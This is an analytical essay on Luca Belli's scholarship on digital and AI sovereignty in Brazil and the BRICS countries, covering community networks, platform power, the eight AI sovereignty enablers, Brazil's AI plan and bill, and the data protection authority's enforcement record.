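# Luca Belli on AI governance in Brazil and the BRICS countries

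## Belli's posts, projects and early ideas about power over networks

Luca Belli is a professor of digital governance and regulation at the law school of Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a private university and research institution in Rio de Janeiro. Belli writes about who makes the rules for digital technology and who has the means to build it, mostly from the standpoint of Brazil and the other BRICS countries. Much of Belli's recent work concerns AI sovereignty, which Belli uses to mean a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. The ideas behind this work go back to arguments from before the current AI boom about how to connect places that telecom operators ignore, and about whether large online platforms have come to rule their users somewhat as states do.

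### Posts and projects

Belli studied law in Turin and took a doctorate in public law at Panthéon-Assas in Paris, according to the faculty page *Luca Belli* at FGV Rio Law. He has lived in Brazil since about 2015. He directs FGV's Center for Technology and Society (CTS-FGV), which researches internet law and policy. Its researchers have analysed the terms of service of 50 online platforms to see how they treat users' rights.

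Since 2018 Belli has also run CyberBRICS, a project based at FGV. The project's own *Cybersecurity Regulations in the BRICS Countries* describes it as the first attempt to compare the digital policies of the BRICS members. The grouping is named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and has since admitted Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. Belli (2025), in *Analysing the AI Sovereignty Debate through the Experience of BRICS Countries*, also counts Saudi Arabia as a member. BRICS began in the 2000s as an informal grouping and became a forum in which governments coordinate policy. Its members' political and legal systems differ enormously, but according to Belli they share an interest in depending less on foreign technology and keeping the freedom to make their own rules. Min Jiang, one of the CyberBRICS fellows, joined in 2019 to work on China and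 later edited a book with Belli on digital sovereignty, the wider power to govern digital infrastructure, data and services.

Belli's third platform is a conference, CPDP LatAm, the Latin American edition of Computers, Privacy and Data Protection. It brings together officials, companies, academics and campaigners, and its organisers build the programme from participants' proposals. For 2026, FGV's *CPDP LatAm 2026* announced two days in August on data governance for digital sovereignty, followed by a day on AI risks. As director, Belli has some influence over what the region's data protection specialists discuss, though it is softer than the influence of a seat on a government body.

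Belli also has seats on two Brazilian government bodies. In February 2024 the presidency's security office issued an order, *Portaria nº 6, de 9 de fevereiro de 2024*, that lists Belli as a full member of the National Cybersecurity Committee, in one of the places reserved for scientific and technological institutions. The term is three years, according to CyberBRICS's *Professor Luca Belli appointed member of the new Brazilian Cybersecurity Committee*. Belli has also sat on the advisory council of the Interministerial Committee for Digital Transformation since July 2025, according to the contributor page *Luca Belli* at Tech Policy Press. The committee brings together federal departments under a 2024 decree, and its advisory council also includes the executive director of InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre. Neither seat lets Belli make rules, but through them the government hears Belli's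 views from inside the policy process, which is relevant context for Belli's published criticism of Brazilian policy.

Much of that criticism concerns two texts, the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD) and PL 2338/2023. Brazil adopted the LGPD, its general data protection law, on 14 August 2018. The law sets out when companies and public bodies may process personal data and what rights people have over that data. The national data protection authority, the ANPD, enforces it. PL 2338/2023 is a bill for a general AI law. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

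### Network self-determination

In 2017 Belli contributed a chapter on "network self-determination" to *Community Networks*, a book by a working group of the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations forum on internet policy. The users of a community network design, build and run it together as a shared resource. Almost four billion people had no internet connection at the time, which Belli attributed largely to commercial incentives. An operator that expects no return from a remote village or a slum stays away, or offers a service so poor that nobody wants it. Where an operator has no competitor, prices can be so high that people give up food to pay for communication.

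That would justify community networks as a useful supplement to the market. Belli goes further and claims that people have a right to associate freely to decide democratically how to design, develop and manage network infrastructure as a common good, so that everyone can seek, impart and receive information and innovation.

Belli starts from the right of peoples to self-determination, set out in Article 1 of the UN Charter and Article 1 of both international human rights covenants. Under this right, peoples freely determine their political status and pursue their economic, social and cultural development. Belli draws on the idea that a community determines its own destiny, and sets aside the right to secede that some lawyers read into the text after decolonisation. He argues that if a community may pursue its own development, and development now depends on connectivity, then the community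 must be able to choose how to organise its network and have a real possibility of carrying out that choice. The right also covers refusing or limiting an internet connection. Some communities prefer a local intranet that connects to the internet only occasionally, and the Fonias Juruá network in the Brazilian Amazon uses radio instead of internet protocols.

Belli then adds the right to "informational self-determination", which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised on 15 December 1983 in a ruling on a national census. Under this right, individuals decide which personal data to disclose, to whom, and for what purposes. The court derived it from the right to develop one's personality freely, and it has since become central to data protection. Belli points out that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights also protects the free development of personality, so the idea is not unique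 to Germany.

Belli sees control over infrastructure, such as cables and antennas, as one of the conditions of control over personal data, because of how internet use is funded. Most online services charge no fee and earn their money from users' data, on terms that hardly anyone reads. Companies applied the same exchange to internet access through zero-rating, in which a few chosen apps do not count against a mobile plan's data allowance. A person who can afford nothing else gets online through a handful of apps, usually foreign, and gives up personal data in return. A community with its own network does not have to accept that exchange.

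Belli concludes from these premises that people should decide for themselves "which kind of technology, applications and content are best suited" to their community. This already goes well beyond cables. It is close to what Belli now says about AI, with a country in place of the community and an AI system in place of the network.

The largest of Belli's examples is Guifi.net, which began in 2004 in Osona, a county in Catalonia where operators had been reluctant to build in rural areas. By 2017 it had about 85,000 users on some 34,000 active nodes, each roughly a household. Members had also built services on it, including 48 web servers, 13 internet telephony servers and 13 radio stations, and the network gave work to 37 certified professionals (some of them small firms) and 13 part-time installers. Catalonia is one of the richer parts of Spain, so poor coverage is not only a problem of poor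 countries.

Guifi.net is good evidence that a community network can work and grow. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because Belli chose the chapter's cases to show that success is possible. Another contributor to the same book, Carlos Rey-Moreno, looked at Africa and found few such networks for the continent's size. Rey-Moreno's reasons included unreliable electricity, the price of the link to the wider internet, a shortage of local technical skills and licensing rules that do not suit small providers. A right to build does little for people who face all of these problems at once, so the main difficulty is meeting Belli's second condition, the real possibility of carrying out the choice.

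The legal argument is also weaker than it looks. The covenants give self-determination to "peoples", and Belli stretches this considerably by extending it to any community, including people in one badly served part of a city. The German right protects individuals' control over their data but does not oblige anyone to provide them with a network. Owning the network removes the need to give up data in exchange for access, but a Guifi.net member who opens Facebook still hands over the same data as any other user.

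The idea probably works better as an argument about policy, and Belli's practical demands concern policy. He wants governments to stop obstructing community networks and to spend on them at least part of the universal access funds that states collect to extend telecom services. Brazil's record is fairly good evidence for this. Its funds took in roughly $7 billion between 2001 and 2016, and Belli cites the federal audit court's finding that only 1% went to programmes for extending access, while 79% went to "unknown" purposes.

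### Platforms and private sovereignty

Zero-rating involves digital platforms, which Belli had been studying for some time. Belli, Curzi and Gaspar (2023) describe a digital platform as both a governance structure, which the company sets up through its own rules, and a technical architecture of standards, protocols and algorithms. Belli's claim about private sovereignty depends on how the two work together.

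Belli and Venturini (2016), in *Private ordering and the rise of terms of service as cyber-regulation*, observe that Montesquieu's separation of powers tends to collapse online. A platform company has quasi-legislative power because it writes its terms of service alone and can change them at its discretion. It has quasi-executive power because it builds those terms into its software, which imposes them on users. It can also have quasi-judicial power, because the terms may send disputes to a procedure the company chooses. The terms may also rule out class actions or name a convenient jurisdiction. In the 50 sets of terms that CTS-FGV analysed, Belli and Venturini saw the wish to avoid liability as a key influence on the clauses about due process and freedom of expression.

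In a 2022 chapter, *Structural power as a critical element of social media platforms private sovereignty*, Belli uses the concept of "structural power" to explain why people obey a company that has no police. The political scientist Susan Strange, who wrote about the concept in 1988, meant the power to shape the structures within which others have to act. In a 2022 interview with the organisation IT for Change, *What countries like China or India do now will shape the evolution*, Belli compared it to designing a labyrinth, where the architect gives no orders but people still go where the doors are. An airport that routes every passenger through the duty-free shop works in the same way. When a company builds a rule into an application, the rule is self-enforcing because the user has no other path to take.

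Belli traces this power to the Clinton administration's deliberate decision in the 1990s to leave much of internet regulation to private companies, partly because contracts and code could apply across borders, unlike national statutes. Belli grants that this was efficient and good for innovation, but also sees it as a clever way for the United States to spread its values and legal structures through its companies, much as European empires once worked through chartered trading companies. Belli thinks the arrangement became untenable around 2014 or 2015, when the largest platforms had outgrown most states.

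Belli uses "regulation" to mean the product of governance, which is the process in which different parties bring their interests together and try to agree on rules. That product may be a statute, but most of the regulation Belli discusses takes other forms, such as technical standards, contracts and software. An algorithm can therefore be a form of regulation as well as its target. Legislators can regulate how a social network ranks posts, while the company uses the ranking algorithm to regulate what its users see.

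But "sovereignty" ordinarily means authority over a territory and its people that others recognise as legitimate and that force can back up. Platforms have no territory and no force, and nobody authorised them to govern. *Virtual sovereignty*, an article in *International Affairs*, accepts that these companies lack legitimacy and so uses the noun only with a qualifier. Greene and Gilbert (2024), in *Social Media and Mass Empowerment*, argue that neither sovereign power nor structural power is an adequate model for companies such as Meta, which would leave Belli without either term. De Gregorio (2022), in *The Law of the Platforms*, separates the powers that platforms exercise by delegation from those they exercise autonomously. A state can presumably take back a power it has delegated, so for delegated powers the state still looks like the sovereign.

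On coercion, Belli can reasonably reply that states need force because people can break laws, whereas users mostly cannot break rules built into software. Belli can agree about legitimacy, since the complaint is that companies lack it. Companies point to users' consent, but Belli and Venturini answer that consent justifies a contract only when both sides understand it and choose freely. In the 2017 chapter, Belli cites an estimate that reading the privacy policies of the websites an average person visits would take eight hours a day for 76 days a year.

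The general claim that platforms escape national governments is harder to defend. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X, formerly Twitter, across the country after the company defied its orders. X complied, paid its fines and came back in October. X was therefore not fully sovereign, since a court could cut it off from a country of 200 million people. Belli could fairly answer that few states would dare to do the same. He had said in 2022 that most governments are in no position to take on the largest companies.

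One of Belli's own examples supports a more modest claim than sovereignty. During the pandemic Belli needed a Covid test, and the pharmacy chain took bookings only through WhatsApp, which gave WhatsApp the time, place and price of the test. The chain chose the app because everyone already used it, not because anyone at WhatsApp had ordered it to, and the customer had no alternative. This is structural power almost exactly as Strange described it. Whether it is also sovereignty seems to matter less than Belli's terminology suggests, because the remedy is the same either way. Belli told IT for Change that states have to pass laws and then enforce them, which even the European Union had done only weakly with its data protection regulation, since for a very large company the fine often costs less than changing the business.

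## AI sovereignty and its eight enablers

Belli's work on platforms was about companies that make rules by building them into software. AI raised the same worry for countries, since a government that imports AI systems also imports the choices their makers built into them. In *Exploring the Key AI Sovereignty Enablers (KASE) of Brazil*, Belli (2023) considered a country sovereign in AI if it can understand, develop and regulate AI systems. He called this essential for keeping control, agency and self-determination over the technology. A country that runs only foreign AI would probably become what Belli calls a "digital colony".

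The definition combines three capacities, and a country can have some without the others. Understanding means that people in the country know how a system works and what effects it may have. Developing means that they can build systems as well as use them. Regulating means writing rules that suit the country and enforcing them. The European Union is strong mainly at regulating. *Digital sovereignty and AI governance* (Santos Júnior, 2026) cites a 2022 article by Calderaro and Blumfelde, who found that the EU had few instruments beyond regulation because it had no leading AI industry, and called this a false promise of sovereignty. Belli would probably agree, since the main point of the 2023 paper is that a good AI law does not make a country sovereign.

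### Self-sufficiency, data localisation and the vendors' version

Belli rejects "AI autarchy", the attempt to make everything at home. He wants countries to have enough strategic autonomy to buy from several suppliers and build some systems themselves.

Data localisation, which means keeping data on servers inside the country, is a different policy. Few countries have both large pools of data and good data policies, so Belli wants countries to share data under common rules, for instance through the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, Convention 108. A service's availability in a country does not guarantee that it complies with local law. Belli's example is the online education platforms that two large US companies supply in Brazil without mentioning how they comply with the LGPD.

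Companies sell a third version of AI sovereignty. In February 2024 the chip maker Nvidia published a blog post that described sovereign AI as a nation's capability to produce AI with "its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". Oracle promises customers AI sovereignty through more control over where they run their AI on Oracle's cloud. Belli reads both companies as telling governments that they need only buy the products. This is a fair reading of Oracle, but Nvidia's wording is closer to Belli's own than he allows, because it includes data and a workforce. It does leave out the capacity to regulate, which would apply to Nvidia too. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) uses the term "sovereignty-as-a-service" for the sale of such products, from sovereign clouds to sovereign language models.

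In 2025 Belli wrote that he had coined the concept of AI sovereignty in 2023, and that US companies took it up after he presented it at two conferences that year. The dates are consistent with his account but do not prove that the companies got the concept from him, and Nvidia says its own programme for national AI began in 2019. Calderaro and Blumfelde were already writing about AI and European digital sovereignty in 2022, the year before Belli says he coined the concept. *Who Can Change Course* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, also cites a layered analysis that Sheikh published in 2022, which showed that strength in regulation or applications can coexist with weakness in chips or cloud computing. Belli's claim to the list of eight enablers is stronger than his claim to the concept.

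### The eight enablers in Brazil

Belli calls the eight elements Key AI Sovereignty Enablers (KASE). Together they form an "AI Sovereignty Stack", in which neglecting one layer weakens the others. The authorities in charge of the layers therefore have to share information and work with competition, consumer protection, energy and telecoms regulators.

The 2023 paper assessed Brazil on each enabler. A year later the government published the Brazilian AI Plan, worth about R$23 billion (roughly $4 billion) for 2024–2028. In *Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA) of 2024*, Johansson Neto, Farias da Costa and Gaspar (2024), who all worked on Belli's CyberBRICS project, compared his diagnosis with the planned spending. They assigned each of the plan's 54 long-term "structural" actions to one enabler and added up the money.

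Data governance comes first, because developers need data to train AI systems. Belli praised Brazil's open data policy and the LGPD, but found that enforcement was at an early stage, data security was uneven, and personal data was concentrated in a few foreign companies. Belli (2025) added in *Soberania em Inteligência Artificial* that Brazil had no national data strategy. About 20% of the structural budget is for data, including R$1 billion for a secure government cloud.

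Belli thinks Brazil threw away a lead in algorithms, meaning software and AI models. The first Lula government made free and open-source software a strategic goal in 2003. The Temer government reversed the policy in 2016, and public bodies turned mainly to foreign software. By 2025 Belli also faulted the original policy for encouraging Brazilians to use free software but not to produce it. Algorithms get 46% of the structural budget, most of it for at least 500 AI projects in industry. Johansson Neto and colleagues doubt that this spending alone will reduce Brazil's dependence much, since the money will mostly go to established industries that also need computing power, connectivity and security.

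In 2023, Belli saw mainly good intentions in Brazil's efforts to build computational capacity. The third Lula government had revived a support programme for semiconductors and halted the sale of Ceitec, the only chip producer in Latin America. Two years later, Belli still considered advanced chips and servers far beyond Brazil's reach. The plan allocates about 20% of its funding to computing, including R$1.8 billion to make the Santos Dumont supercomputer one of the five most powerful in the world.

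Belli's most distinctive criticism is that many Brazilians lack meaningful connectivity, which means reliable, fast and affordable internet access. The number of connected Brazilians had doubled in a decade, but over 70% of them, and about 85% of those on lower incomes, mainly accessed the few apps in their zero-rating plans. Belli's source is a 2021 report by the consumer group Idec on Brazil's lower-income classes, so the 70% may not hold for the whole connected population. In 2025 he cited a newer figure from Cetic, a Brazilian centre for internet statistics, according to which 78% of the population lacked meaningful connectivity.

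Zero-rating concentrates training data in the hands of companies whose apps are exempt from the data allowance, usually the dominant social networks. People on tight budgets spend most of their time online in these apps, and the owners collect their personal data. A Brazilian competitor cannot build a comparable data set because it never gets the users. The owners can train AI models on data that nobody else has, test them on a huge number of users, and offer the finished product to the same people inside an exempt app, as Meta does with its assistant, Meta AI. The plan has no structural funding for connectivity, and Belli concludes that Brazil's spending on models and computing will be of little use if most Brazilians cannot easily reach the results.

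The point about reaching users is probably stronger than the one about training data. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta cannot simply train models on their content, and developers train language models largely on text from the open web. Ending zero-rating would make it easier for a Brazilian AI service to compete, but it might not move many people away from the apps they already use. India has had strict net neutrality rules since 2016, and WhatsApp dominates there too.

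Brazil does best on electricity. Belli wrote that the country was energy-independent and met 70–80% of its yearly needs from renewables, mostly hydropower, although droughts and weak planning could make power much more expensive. The plan gives electricity only 2%. Johansson Neto and colleagues attribute this to the existing surplus. Santos Júnior sees a missed opportunity, because Brazil could use its clean power as leverage when foreign companies want to build data centres. In 2025 Belli also raised the environmental impact and argued that cloud companies should report their energy use to regulators, since they already measure it in detail.

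Belli welcomed a national education policy of January 2023 but objected that Brazil still treated digital literacy as a priority only for the young. Hardly any adults had been taught it, although AI may change their jobs. In 2025 he widened this enabler to include keeping talent in the country. He proposed lower payroll taxes for AI specialists and income tax cuts for those who return from abroad, as in Italy. Education gets 11% of the structural budget.

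Brazil had many cybersecurity rules for single sectors but no general law or national agency. A December 2023 decree created a national cybersecurity policy and the committee on which Belli now sits. He considers the committee a very positive step, but Brazil still lacked the law and the agency when he returned to the subject in 2025. The plan allocates 1% of its funding to cybersecurity.

The last enabler on the 2023 list is an "appropriate regulatory framework". Belli thought the AI bill, PL 2338/2023, was laudable but would probably be ineffective unless someone was given the job of turning its flexible terms into specific duties. In mid-2026 the bill was still pending in the Chamber of Deputies. Johansson Neto and colleagues found no structural action centered on regulation, while Santos Júnior puts support for regulation and governance at about 0.45% of the plan's total.

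### What Belli means by AI safety

The eighth enabler has changed more than any other. It was a regulatory framework in 2023 and became "AI-related risks" in Belli's 2025 article on the BRICS, where he stresses that risk-based regulation is necessary but not sufficient. Belli (2026) calls it "AI safety frameworks" in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*.

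Belli uses this term for standards that make models robust, predictable and aligned with "domestic governance standards". They let a state adopt open systems without exposing critical infrastructure to breakdowns or exploitation. In AI safety research, alignment usually refers to whether a system pursues the goals its developers or users intend, and a central fear is that humans will lose control of very capable systems. Belli mainly worries that a country will lose control to foreign companies and governments.

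Regulation is still part of the framework. In 2026 Belli wants governments to use it in every layer, through rules on data portability, audits and open standards. This is sensible, since competition and procurement rules matter as much for cloud computing as for models. But it means an assessment of the eighth enabler in 2023 measures something different from one in 2026.

### Agency, interoperability and openness

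In the 2026 article, Belli keeps the 2023 definition but changes how he judges whether a country is sovereign. He now asks whether a state "retains the capacity to make consequential choices" and no longer expects it to control every layer. He bases this approach on three pillars.

Agency is the capacity to choose freely while depending on others. A state has it if it can switch providers, impose conditions on them, adapt technology to its own languages and needs, and take part in writing international rules. Interoperability makes switching practical because systems that share standards are easier to replace. Switching also requires alternatives, so Belli wants industrial policy that creates them. Openness lowers the cost of entry, but large companies can build open components into closed products and keep most of the profit. A state without people who can modify or audit open software also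 remains dependent on those who can.

Most countries are too small to build these alternatives alone. Belli therefore proposes "cooperative digital sovereignty", in which states buy computing power together, link their data and research networks, and agree on common standards. Development banks, such as the New Development Bank founded by the BRICS countries, could help finance this. Belli admits that identifying areas for cooperation is easier than building institutions that last when the members have unequal capabilities and compete with one another.

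Belli also wants to expose "sovereignty-washing", the use of the word for projects that give a country no real agency. His two examples of suspect projects are local clouds that depend on foreign providers and "national" AI systems built on models that outsiders control. He proposes testing whether a project leaves the country freer to choose for itself, reduces lock-in (the cost and difficulty of leaving a supplier), and keeps systems open without adding new weak points.

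### Two hard cases

A country gains little independent choice from a data centre that a foreign cloud company builds and runs there. National authorities can inspect the building, and the data no longer have to leave the country. But the company still controls the software, the updates and the supply of chips, and its home government can give it orders. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for some weeks. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) argues that US companies have a strong commercial incentive to keep serving foreign customers, but treats the June directive as proof that a government can override that incentive.

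The data centre does even worse on lock-in. According to *Who Can Change Course*, moving an essential service to another provider may mean rewriting applications, transferring large data sets, replacing identity and monitoring services, rebuilding fine-tuned models and retraining staff. Having the servers nearby makes none of this easier. On the third test, the country gains little openness and may add a weak point if the company administers the site from abroad. A contract could improve all three results by requiring open standards, a tested exit plan and local staff who can run the centre alone. Brazil's planned government cloud faces this problem, since Santos Júnior notes that it may contract foreign providers for the services it was meant to bring home.

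Building a national model on foreign weights, the numbers a model learns in training, gives a country more control than Belli's 2026 example suggests. Once the country has downloaded the weights, it can run the model on its own machines and adapt it, for example to Brazilian Portuguese, and the developer cannot easily take the model back. In 2025 Belli recommended building on open models, including foreign ones such as BLOOM and, with more reservations, Llama. That advice is consistent with his 2026 example if "externally controlled" means that the country can use the model only through the developer's servers, or under a licence that the developer can use against it.

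With downloadable weights and a permissive licence, the project passes the test of independent choice. Lock-in is modest because the country can switch to another base model, although it must repeat the fine-tuning and still relies on others to release better models. Openness without new vulnerabilities is the hardest test. The country cannot tell from the weights what data went into training, and hidden flaws are difficult to find, so passing depends on whether it has people who can audit the model. Santos Júnior supports the more favourable view, expecting dependence to spread less from one layer to the next where a state can substitute open-weight models and buy its technology in separate parts.

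Both results also depend on what the projects are compared with. Either project may be better than renting a foreign model in a foreign data centre, and neither is as good as a domestic alternative, though often none exists. Under Belli's tests, a project should increase choice and reduce lock-in, but he does not say compared with what.

### Is full sovereignty an illusion?

*Sovereign by necessity* finds that two states produce frontier AI and that no other state is on a credible path to doing so independently. Even those two rely on others for advanced chip-making. Shreya Joshi, who studied India and the United Arab Emirates for the Carnegie Endowment, also considers complete sovereignty unrealistic for most nations.

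Belli accepts this. In 2023 he called the full stack an ideal that may not be feasible for every country, and in 2026 he describes self-sufficiency as impossible for most. He argues that a country can still manage its dependence well or badly. This is convincing, but it brings his position close to that of the critics. *Sovereign by necessity* recommends "managed interdependence", as does *Sovereign AI* (2025) for developing economies such as India. His argument is also hard to reconcile with the definition, because a country that can switch between several foreign suppliers but builds nothing has a good deal of agency, yet lacks one of the three capacities in the definition. Belli would presumably answer that such a country should develop something narrower than frontier models, for instance models for particular sectors, public services or specialised hardware.

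### Eight priorities without a ranking

Belli's framework would give a finance ministry little help in setting priorities. He wrote in 2025 that the enablers are "all equally important", and he gives no thresholds for how much computing power or digital literacy is enough. By contrast, *Sovereign AI* combines four pillars, including data, computing and control over models, into a weighted index of sovereignty. The weights can be arbitrary, but choosing them requires a planner to state priorities. Santos Júnior also criticizes Belli for listing what a state needs without explaining why a given state attends to some enablers and neglects others. His own explanation is that dependent countries invest where costs are lower and the benefits stay in the country.

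In their budget study, Belli's colleagues Johansson Neto et al. warn that spending on different enablers is hard to compare, because costs differ and Brazil already has plenty of electricity. A low share of spending can therefore mean either that an enabler is neglected or that the problem is small.

Belli's partial answer in 2026 is to start with a body that coordinates all the layers, then move to regulation and targeted investment. This orders the types of policy but not the enablers. His claim that neglecting one layer endangers the whole stack would support strengthening the weakest layer first. In Brazil that would probably mean connectivity and cybersecurity, which together receive about 1% of the structural budget. Belli comes close to this view when he writes that ignoring how people get online may be among the most damaging mistakes in AI policy, but he does not turn it into a general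 rule.

### The right of peoples and the power of states

Belli grounds AI sovereignty in the right of peoples to self-determination, as he had done with network self-determination. But a people and its government can want different things. A government with plentiful data, strong computing and good cybersecurity can use AI to watch its critics. Roberts argued in 2024 that discussions of digital sovereignty must ask whether control is legitimate as well as who has it. Mügge found the same year that the European debate on AI sovereignty gave more weight to competitiveness and legal independence than to citizens.

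Belli replies with the idea of "good digital sovereignty", which he set out in CyberBRICS's *Building Good Digital Sovereignty through Digital Public Infrastructures and Digital Commons*. In his view, any entity, including an individual, company or local community, can be digitally sovereign if it understands technology and can use it for its own benefit. He calls it "rather paternalistic" to assume that only states qualify. In 2025 he acknowledged that some uses of the term come close to authoritarian control or plain protectionism, and said that AI sovereignty should serve individual and democratic control.

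This answers the objection as a statement of values, but the framework does not put those values into practice. Its definition concerns a country's capacity, and the 2025 article on the BRICS refers to the "prerogative and capacity of sovereign states". The 2023 list at least included data protection and citizens' rights under regulation. The 2026 version requires models to comply with domestic standards, whatever those are, and none of its three tests covers whether citizens can challenge how their own government uses AI. For Brazil, Belli has a firmer legal basis in Article 219 of the constitution, which makes the country's technological autonomy a goal of public policy. Article 219 justifies state action without appeal to the right of peoples, but it does not help countries whose constitutions lack such a clause.

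## Brazil's data protection law and AI bill: the problem of enforcement

Belli considers the LGPD a modern law that Brazil hardly enforces, and he expects an AI law to go the same way. Belli put the argument most briefly in the 2023 paper on the eight enablers. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. An AI law has to use flexible terms, so that it can adapt as the technology changes.
2. Flexible terms on matters such as transparency or risk management have little effect until a regulator or a standards body specifies what companies must do.
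3. In data protection, Brazil gave this task to an authority that seemed "ineffective by design".
4. An AI law that relies on the same kind of authority therefore risks having little effect.

Few people would dispute that an AI law needs some flexible terms. The argument depends on whether vague duties are ineffective unless they are specified further, and on whether the ANPD is as weak as Belli thinks. The phrase "by design" also implies that whoever created the authority wanted it weak, which is much harder to prove than a shortage of staff.

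### The first AI bill

Belli, Gaspar and Curzi had already applied much of this argument to an earlier bill, PL 21/2020, in *AI Regulation in Brazil* (2022). Their article came out online in 2022 and in a journal issue in 2023, the year senators began work on PL 2338/2023, so it is easy to mistake for a comment on the later bill.

Congressman Eduardo Bismarck introduced PL 21/2020 in February 2020. The Chamber of Deputies put it on a fast track in July 2021 and passed it that September. The bill had ten articles, compared with 85 in the European Commission's draft AI Act, and left specific rules to existing regulators.

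Belli and colleagues based their criticism on the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can still shape it but does not know what effects it will have. Once the effects are visible, the technology is so embedded in society that it is hard to change its course. They accused Brazil of an "anti-Collingridge logic" that gave up both advantages. Congress was about to regulate early, but in terms too weak to influence how AI developed, and the government had made little use of the knowledge already available.

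Belli and his colleagues begin with Brazil's 2021 AI strategy. From December 2019 to March 2020, the science ministry consulted the public on a draft, and received 908 comments on its website and 12 more directly. The strategy it adopted in April 2021 listed 73 actions, most with no one named as responsible, and had no budget, precise timetable or clear measures of success. Belli and his colleagues concluded that the ministry had given the comments little weight. They were not neutral, because their own centre, CTS-FGV, had used the consultation to propose an independent body to review and license algorithmic decision systems, and the strategy did not include one. They also based their conclusion mostly on how general the strategy was, and did not trace particular comments through the drafts.

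They have better evidence about the committee that the ministry set up to carry out the strategy. It met behind closed doors, and the ministry did not explain how it chose whom to invite. The authors asked by email to attend and got no answer. Trade associations are usually non-profits in law and can be mistaken for civil society groups, so the authors sorted participants by the interests they represented. At the first meeting, 42% came from government and about 25% from business associations. The ANPD did not attend until the fourth meeting. It was also absent from a working group on legislation and ethics, whose members included Facebook, Microsoft and IBM. By December 2021 the group had met twice and produced nothing concrete.

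According to the paper, the bill also contradicted existing Brazilian laws. The LGPD defines non-discrimination as the "impossibility" of processing personal data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes, whereas PL 21/2020 only required developers to "mitigate the possibility". The LGPD also entitles people to clear information about the criteria behind any fully automated decision that affects their interests, but the bill limited such transparency to systems that posed a considerable risk to fundamental rights.

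The charge that the bill contradicted consumer law is weaker, because the authors report that the final text made suppliers strictly liable to consumers, in line with the consumer code. The bill's general liability rule did make victims prove fault, a burden they compared to the *probatio diabolica* of Roman law, a proof that nobody can supply.

PL 21/2020 stalled in the Senate, which in 2022 appointed a commission of legal experts to propose a better bill. Belli and colleagues thought the commission did its best to consult widely, although they repeated the criticism that it consisted only of lawyers and had no black member. Its draft became PL 2338/2023, so the charge of ignoring available knowledge applies much less to the second bill.

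Their account of the ANPD is still relevant. The authority had existed only since November 2020. By mid-2022 it had just grown from 36 to 72 staff, most of them on loan from other agencies and new to data protection. Only two or three had a technical background, according to an informal estimate from ANPD staff. The authority also had not told companies how to apply the LGPD to AI. For instance, the law requires companies to give people "clear and adequate information" about an automated decision, but nobody had explained what that means for a system that uses a vast number of variables.

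### The ChatGPT petition

In May 2023 Belli published an article arguing that ChatGPT violated the LGPD, and petitioned the data protection authority, the ANPD, to act against its developer, OpenAI. BMA Advogados' *Data Protection and Large Language Models* (2023), a law firm's briefing, lists the suspected breaches: OpenAI gave people too little information, had no legal basis for processing their data, failed to respect their rights under the LGPD, and had not appointed a data protection officer for people to contact about their data.

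The ANPD did little with Belli's petition at first. In July 2023 the fact-checking outlet Aos Fatos asked what was happening, and the ANPD replied in *Reportagem sobre fiscalização chat GPT* (2023) that it had received two requests about ChatGPT. One was a petition from someone who said that OpenAI had not properly honoured a right, a description that fits Belli's, and the other was a complaint about a possible data leak. The ANPD was monitoring both, a stage that comes before any formal inspection. It had opened one proceeding, prompted by a press report about a leak, to establish the extent of the leak and apply the LGPD's rules on reporting such incidents. That proceeding did not address Belli's question of whether OpenAI had a legal basis for using the data.

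Italy's data protection authority had moved faster than the ANPD, under the European regulation that inspired much of the LGPD. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and by the end of April the company had published more information, given users ways to object and added age checks. But BMA Advogados noted that no data protection authority had reached a definitive position on ChatGPT by October 2023.

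In the same month as its reply to Aos Fatos, the ANPD issued its first fine under the LGPD. Carvalho, Baptista and Alves, of the law firm Hogan Lovells, reported that it fined a small telemarketing company 14,400 reais (about $3,000). The company had offered lists of voters' phone numbers for election campaigns and had no data protection officer. Belli accused OpenAI of lacking one too. An authority with few staff might well start with small, simple cases, but this leaves the largest companies until last.

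Two years later, Belli, Kremer and colleagues (2025), in *IA Generativa e LGPD*, checked seven popular AI services against 14 basic requirements of the LGPD and the ANPD's rules. Five researchers separately read the privacy policies and related documents and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the policy existed in Portuguese. Gemini, Claude and Meta AI met 11 of the 14 requirements, ChatGPT 9, Copilot 8, Grok 6 and DeepSeek 5. Only Gemini and Meta AI named their data protection officer, and only Claude listed all the rights the LGPD gives people. None fully explained its transfers of data abroad.

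ChatGPT's documents did mention a legal basis for using publicly available data and a way to contact the data protection officer, so on paper OpenAI had dealt with two of the objections from 2023. The study is fairly good evidence of weak enforcement, because an official without technical training could check most of the requirements in an afternoon. It does not show what the companies do with personal data, since a company can publish a good policy and break it.

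### The ANPD's record since 2024

The ANPD was much tougher on Meta, which had changed its privacy policy so that it could train AI on people's public posts. On 2 July 2024 the ANPD barred the company from using Brazilian data this way and set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $8,800) for each day it failed to comply, according to Associated Press' *Brazil data regulator bans Meta from mining data to train AI models*. The regulator cited an imminent risk of serious damage to people's fundamental rights. The law blog Lawrope reports that the ANPD also rejected a request from Meta because the company gave no clear plan or dates for the necessary changes. At the end of August the ANPD let Meta resume, after the company agreed to notify users and make it easier for them to object.

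The Meta case is the best evidence against Belli's argument. The ANPD had no specific rule on AI training, so it applied the general terms of the LGPD to Meta, one of the world's largest companies, and Meta changed its practice. Flexible terms can therefore have an effect before anyone specifies them, if the regulator is willing to apply them case by case. But this practice was unusually easy to detect because Meta had announced it in its privacy policy. A regulator needs more technical staff to detect practices that companies have not announced.

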